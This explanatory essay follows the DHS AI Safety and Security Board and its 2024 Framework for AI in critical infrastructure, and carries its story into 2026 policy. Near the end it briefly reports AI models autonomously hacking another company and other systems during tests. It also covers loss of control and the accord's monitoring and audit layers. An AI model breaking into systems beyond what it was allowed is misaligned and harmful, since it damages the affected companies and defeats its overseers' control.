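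Inviting the developers was reasonable, but doing so while waiving the open-meetings law and keeping them outside the conflict-of-interest rules is much harder to defend. Some of the discussion would have been sensitive, such as any about weak points in the power grid, but the law already lets agencies close individual sessions for reasons like that. Mayorkas could also have asked members to declare their interests publicly and to sit out discussions that affected their own products, but he instead expressed confidence in them.

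### The missing open-source developers

Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, liked the idea of the Board and thought it could explain how AI systems work and bring developers and infrastructure companies together. But he told ITPro he was worried that the AI developers on it mostly sold closed models, which customers can use but cannot download or inspect. Because these companies compete with open-source models, which are often free, he said they had an incentive to advise against open models "for 'safety reasons'" when doing so would really benefit their own profits.

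Goldman listed some of the companies missing from the board: Meta, which releases its Llama models in partly open form; Elon Musk's xAI, which had released its Grok-1 model; and Hugging Face and Databricks, which promote open-source AI. "We were snubbed," wrote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Mayorkas does not seem to have answered this objection in public. At the RSA Conference he said that the Board needed a range of technology companies that handle and protect critical data, which is true but has nothing to do with whether their models are open. A defender could add that some companies release both open and closed models. Google, for example, kept its main models closed but had released a family of open models called Gemma that February.

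National policy did not produce the outcome Thacker feared. Biden had asked the Commerce Department to consider the question of open models, and it reported in July 2024 that it saw no need to restrict them for the time being. "We recognize the importance of open systems," said Alan Davidson, a senior official there, in an interview carried by Fortune (2024). DHS used an open-source model in its investigations pilot and liked the flexibility.

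The Board's membership did not decide the dispute over open models, so Thacker's worry about its effects looks somewhat overstated in hindsight. But he was right that the Board lacked people who release such models, and with 13 spare seats it could have included at least one. A water utility that downloads a free model may have no supplier to call when the model malfunctions, and they could have advised the Board on that problem.

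### Meta, X and the YouTube problem

Mayorkas said he left out social media companies because theirs was "a discrete line of endeavor" that he did not feel was central to the Board's work, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. FedScoop noted that social media is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which gives his reasoning some support.

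But Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, both had seats, so Mayorkas clearly did not mean that owning a social network ruled a company out. He presumably chose Alphabet for its AI models and cloud business and ignored YouTube.

Leaving out Meta because of its social networks was inconsistent with including Alphabet for its AI work, since Alphabet also owned a social network. Meta built some of the most widely used AI models, and DHS knew this because Meta was a partner in the pilots. Leaving out X is easier to justify because Musk built his models at xAI, which was then a separate company, but that doesn't explain why xAI was also absent.

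Mayorkas's reasoning would have been more consistent if he had said that he wanted the companies infrastructure depends on today. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing services to banks, hospitals and utilities, so a fault in their systems could spread quickly through several sectors. Under this test, Alphabet would have qualified and Meta, which had no comparable business, might not have. But Anthropic would not obviously have qualified, because it was still a fairly young company selling access to a chatbot and its models.

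His explanation is also hard to reconcile with what he said about fakes on the same call. If altered videos were a reason to have the Board, the companies that run the sites where people share them were relevant to its work.

### What "safe" meant at the first meeting

The Board first met on 6 May 2024. Mayorkas described the meeting the next day in an RSA Conference session with Chowdhury, *Homeland Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and at a roundtable with reporters. The public could not attend the meeting and DHS did not have to publish minutes, so his account is most of the available evidence.

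Mayorkas gave few details. SC Media reported that the members had a "very robust discussion" about "what the definition of 'safe' is". They also discussed dual use, meaning that the same AI can help both attackers and defenders, and the basic principles and division of responsibilities that would guide their work. He said they would meet quarterly but "converse daily", and he hoped that a board with so many international companies could also help align different countries' rules.

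The safety board had to begin by debating the word "safe" because its members could mean different things by it. An airline might call software safe if it never causes a crash. A civil rights lawyer would also want to know whether it wrongly flags Black passengers, and a security officer would want to know whether a foreign government can break into it.

Mayorkas sided with a broad definition of safety. He said in GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'* that the members had told him the effects of AI on civil rights and civil liberties "really are part and parcel of safety". The Record reported from the conference that several of them had warned that AI might perpetuate "implicit bias". This gave the six members from civil society and academia some visible influence on the Board's first discussion, though they were outnumbered. The broad definition also matched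 the promise about bias in his April 2023 speech.

His idea of safety therefore covered attacks that use AI, harm to people's rights, and AI that fails while an essential service depends on it. None of the published accounts of the meeting mentions loss of control, a different problem in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily correct or stop it.

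The closest Mayorkas came to mentioning loss of control was his remark, quoted by The Record, that the Board would help to "guard against unintended consequences of the use of AI". The phrase is too vague to show that he had loss of control in mind. It would cover a system that escaped its operators, but also a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong bill. *Exploring the Power and Possibilities of AI* (McDonough, 2024), the conference's own write-up, applies it to the unintended consequences of badly planned policies.

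The members could have raised the problem. DHS had included "emergent risks" in the Board's scope, and Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both signed a public statement in May 2023 that said mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Perhaps they raised it on 6 May and Mayorkas left it out of his summary. Because the meeting was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the members dismissed the problem, postponed it or never discussed it.

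The same difficulty arose in August 2026, when the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but kept it from the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Mayorkas was more open in one respect, because his Board published its framework, though it met in private.

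Loss of control eventually reached the department's agenda through Congress. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They cited a recent case in which OpenAI's models had hacked another AI company autonomously, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The victim was Hugging Face, one of the open-source developers that had no seat on the Board.

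## The November 2024 framework and what outlasted Mayorkas's term

On 29 April 2024, three days after Mayorkas announced the Board and before it first met in May, DHS published AI safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, which CISA had prepared under Executive Order 14110. The department also submitted the report on AI and weapons that the order required. In the announcement, DHS (2024) quoted Mayorkas as saying that AI could transform infrastructure but "carries the risk of making those systems vulnerable in new ways".

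### Three kinds of risk

CISA started with federal agencies' assessments of AI in each sector. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses, most commonly prediction. Operators had mainly added AI to work that was already partly automated and used it less for complex tasks such as simulation.

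CISA then sorted the dangers into three kinds. The first is an attack that uses AI, such as a hacker using a model to help break into a water plant. The second is an attack on an AI system that an operator relies on. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists examples such as tampering with the system's data and interrupting its service. The third is a failure of design or implementation, which can happen without an attacker if an operator maintains a tool badly or staff trust it too much or too little.

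The advice followed NIST's general framework, telling operators to put someone in charge of AI risk, work out where they use AI, measure what could go wrong and act on the results. Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* pointed out that none of this was mandatory and that security experts had called for regulation. CISA also told operators to find out where they depended on AI vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly". A large bank might be able to negotiate this with a frontier lab, but a small-town water utility has little hope of doing so.

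In a June memo, Mayorkas made AI one of the department's infrastructure priorities for the next two years. MeriTalk reported that he signed the memo on 14 June and released it six days later. The other priorities included threats from the Chinese government. HSToday's *DHS Outlines National Priorities for Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* also listed weak supply chains, climate risks and dependence on space systems. Mayorkas again treated AI as both a threat and a tool. Nextgov's *DHS highlights AI as a threat and asset to critical infrastructure* reported that the memo encouraged operators to look for ways AI could strengthen their own cyber defences.

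### Who should do what

On 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election, DHS published the Framework. It kept CISA's three kinds of risk and added a four-level scale of harm, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarised in *Setting the Standard*. The lowest level covers faults that disrupt service to a local population. The second covers failures that affect a whole sector, and the third covers failures that spread between sectors. The top level covers AI that causes widespread harm to safety or rights, or that gives someone significant help in making or using weapons.

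The main new element was a division of labour among five groups. The examples in the table come from two law firms, Baker McKenzie and Alston & Bird, and from Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

| Group | Examples of what DHS recommended |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet hardware and software suppliers; protect data centres physically; watch for unusual activity |
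| AI developers | Test models for dangerous capabilities, bias and ways they might fail; help infrastructure customers assess the risks themselves; support independent assessments of higher-risk models |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions; protect customer data used to adapt a model; tell the public how they use AI |
| Civil society, including universities and consumer groups | Help to develop standards; research ways of testing AI for infrastructure; educate policymakers and the public |
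| Public sector | Advance standards through law and regulation; fund basic research on AI safety; avoid discriminatory uses of AI |

Nothing in the Framework is binding. A company can ignore all of it without facing a penalty from DHS.

According to Alston & Bird, DHS asked developers to adopt a strategy for identifying capabilities associated with "autonomous activity", as well as capabilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences. This request went further than Mayorkas usually did in his own remarks, and it comes closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the published accounts of the Board's first meeting. But it only asks developers to identify these capabilities, and Alston & Bird mention no level of autonomy at which a developer should hold a model back.

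### A power company adopts a model

Suppose a power company wants to use a frontier lab's model to predict equipment faults and advise its control room on rerouting electricity. This is realistic, since Security Today reports that AI was already helping to prevent blackouts.

Before selling the model, the lab should test it for dangerous capabilities and for reliability, including in unusual conditions such as an ice storm. It should also give the power company enough information to judge the risk for itself. If the model poses a heightened risk to the grid, the lab should also support an outside assessment. The cloud provider that runs the model should check its own suppliers, control who has access and set up a clear way to report suspicious activity.

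The power company has to decide whether the model suits the job. It should protect the customer records it uses to adapt the model, have a backup in case the model fails, and keep a person involved in any decision that could black out a neighbourhood. Once the model is in use, the company should track its performance and share the results with the lab, which may otherwise never learn how the model behaves on a real grid. University researchers could help design realistic tests. If the power failed anyway, public agencies would handle the emergency.

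The arrangement is voluntary, so if the lab refused to share its test results, the power company could not get DHS to compel it. The power company could buy from another supplier or write the duties into its contract with the lab, which would make them enforceable between the two companies. For a small operator, the most useful part of the Framework is probably its ready-made list of things to ask a supplier for.

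### What Mayorkas claimed for it

"This is not a document that advances theories," Mayorkas told reporters on the day of the release, according to Federal News Network. He credited industry with helping to make the guidelines practical. Miliard's *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere* also quotes his claim that the Framework was "far more detailed and inclusive than voluntary commitments previously made". That claim seems fair, since the best-known earlier commitments, which AI companies made to the White House in 2023, gave no duties to power companies or airlines.

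He also described it as "descriptive and not prescriptive", according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). That is an odd description of recommendations that he said, on the same call, companies "can and should" implement. He seems to have meant that DHS did not want to dictate methods while the technology was changing so quickly. For the same reason, he called the Framework "a living document", as Boak (2024) reported for the Associated Press. But he had about two months left in office, so revising it would largely fall to others.

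He said that all 23 members of the Board, one more than in April, supported the practices. He expected members to follow the guidelines and to "catalyze" other organizations to do the same. He had already spoken to individual companies about implementing them.

The members' public statements were supportive but vague. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said "we support this effort", and IBM's Arvind Krishna, quoted in IBM's *DHS*, called the Framework "a powerful tool". Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more measured in Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. He praised the Framework's emphasis on evaluating models and testing their security, and called these "key areas for continued analysis and discussion". Neither Huang nor Amodei named anything his company would do differently.

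Finally, Mayorkas claimed that the Framework could help harmonize rules, and he wanted companies to adopt it "across the Atlantic" as well as at home. This was ambitious, because the European Union had already passed a binding law, the AI Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained that the Act classifies AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk and requires risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight before such a system goes on the market. Some of these duties resemble the Framework's, so a company could prepare for both at once, but following American guidance would not exempt it from European law.

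### The case for and against voluntary guidance

Mayorkas hoped that wide adoption of the framework would "ward off precipitous regulation", meaning laws that did not move "at the speed of business" and held back American innovation. A simpler argument for his approach was that operators were already installing AI and needed advice, while no comprehensive regulation of AI in infrastructure existed, DHS could not create it alone, and Congress might take years. Morrison Foerster thought that organizations could put the recommendations into practice immediately and that they might become the industry standard.

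A search found no critics of the Framework itself, but the Biden administration had already made the main objection to this kind of policy. The White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) on 30 April, the day after CISA's guidelines came out. The fact sheet stressed minimum security requirements and cited the national cyber strategy's recognition of "the limits of a voluntary approach to risk management".

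That passage was about infrastructure security in general, but there is no obvious reason AI should be an exception. Careful companies are the most likely to follow voluntary advice, and they need it least. A power company that skips the tests also saves money while exposing hospitals and households to the risk of a blackout.

Mayorkas's remark about warding off regulation is also in tension with the Framework, which encouraged governments to advance AI standards through law and regulation. He could reply that he objected only to "precipitous" rules. But if companies backed the guidance partly because it might prevent legislation, their support is weak evidence that they would follow it.

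Biden's order allowed 240 days for steps towards making parts of the April guidelines mandatory. Counted from the guidelines' publication, that period ended on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before Trump took office.

The department had few powers and little time, so publishing the Framework was sensible. But it was premature to offer it as a reason to hold off on regulation, because nobody yet knew whether companies would follow it.

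### The end of the Board

Mayorkas told reporters that he could not speak for the next administration but "certainly" hoped the Board would continue. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* reported that Trump's transition team had not yet arrived at DHS. Associated Press' *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure* quoted Mayorkas acknowledging that future policy was "the president-elect's prerogative".

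Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Board's original basis, on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The same day, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed every member of every DHS advisory committee, so the Board still formally existed but had no members. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* quotes his stated reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first.

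On 29 January, Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" in a letter the committee published. He urged the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements. His examples included school safety, shipping on the Great Lakes and an unfinished investigation of the Salt Typhoon hack of telephone networks. He mentioned the AI Board only in an attached list of committees, so its loss does not seem to have been his main worry.

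DHS formally abolished the Board, along with seven other bodies, effective 7 March 2025. *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cited Executive Order 14217, which Trump had issued in February to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and said that ending the committees was in the department's "best interest". It gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention the dispute over company chiefs. The Board had existed for just over ten months, and its members had served for less than nine.

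One of the other seven bodies was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which government and infrastructure operators had worked together on security. Its closure may have damaged the Framework more than the Board's closure did. According to Baker McKenzie, Mayorkas wrote in his cover letter that DHS intended to work with infrastructure companies to adapt the guidance to each sector. The council would have been an obvious place to do that work.

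### Whether the Framework endured

Mayorkas was more confident about the Framework than about the Board. According to Miliard's account of the call, he said "this framework will endure." He had some reason to think so, since companies could keep using the guidance whatever happened to the Board or to Biden's order. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump told officials soon after taking office to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. The Framework was a less obvious target because it did not impose any regulation.

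CISA's *Partner AI Publications* web page lists the Framework and describes it as "groundbreaking guidance". But the page is undated, and a listing does not show that anyone uses the Framework. Better evidence would be a utility that had put the recommended duties into a contract, or a lab that had changed its testing because of them. The praise from Huang and Krishna is weaker evidence, especially as both sat on the Board that helped to write the Framework.

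His prediction is therefore unproven. His description of the Framework as a living document seems more doubtful, because DHS abolished the group best placed to update it.

### The same companies in 2026

In March 2026, Trump named members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Presidents have appointed similar panels since 1933. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) lists 13 appointees, most of them executives and investors. Two of them, Huang and AMD's Lisa Su, had also served on Mayorkas's Board.

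The council included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Mayorkas had left out of the Board, but not OpenAI's Sam Altman or anyone from Microsoft. Goldman noted that the physicist John Martinis was the council's only academic researcher, whereas the Board had six members from civil society and academia. The council advises on American leadership in technology and on the workforce, while the Board's role was specifically to advise on keeping infrastructure safe.

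In June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony the previous month because he feared a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared the voluntary arrangement with the requirement Trump had revoked in January 2025.

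The new order also encourages developers to give certain infrastructure operators, as well as the government, access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days. If the power company in the earlier example were among those operators, it could spend a month looking for problems before the public, including hackers, could use the model. The Framework recommended that developers help customers assess risks, but the law firms' summaries mention no period of early access.

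On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's current name for AI, with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that the companies accepted, all of them inside or close to the company. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. Companies should also keep their models from hacking into other systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done or nearly done during tests.

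The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Neither Mascellino nor later reports on the accord trace it to Mayorkas's Board or Framework. Like the Framework, the accord relies on companies to keep their promises voluntarily, but it covers only companies that build or supply frontier AI, while DHS addressed the whole chain from data centre to power station. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the six signatories. The accord is firmer on auditing because its signatories agreed to hire auditors and later set a date for doing so, whereas DHS had asked developers to support independent assessments of higher-risk models.

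They settled that date at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on directors is looser. The White House said each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
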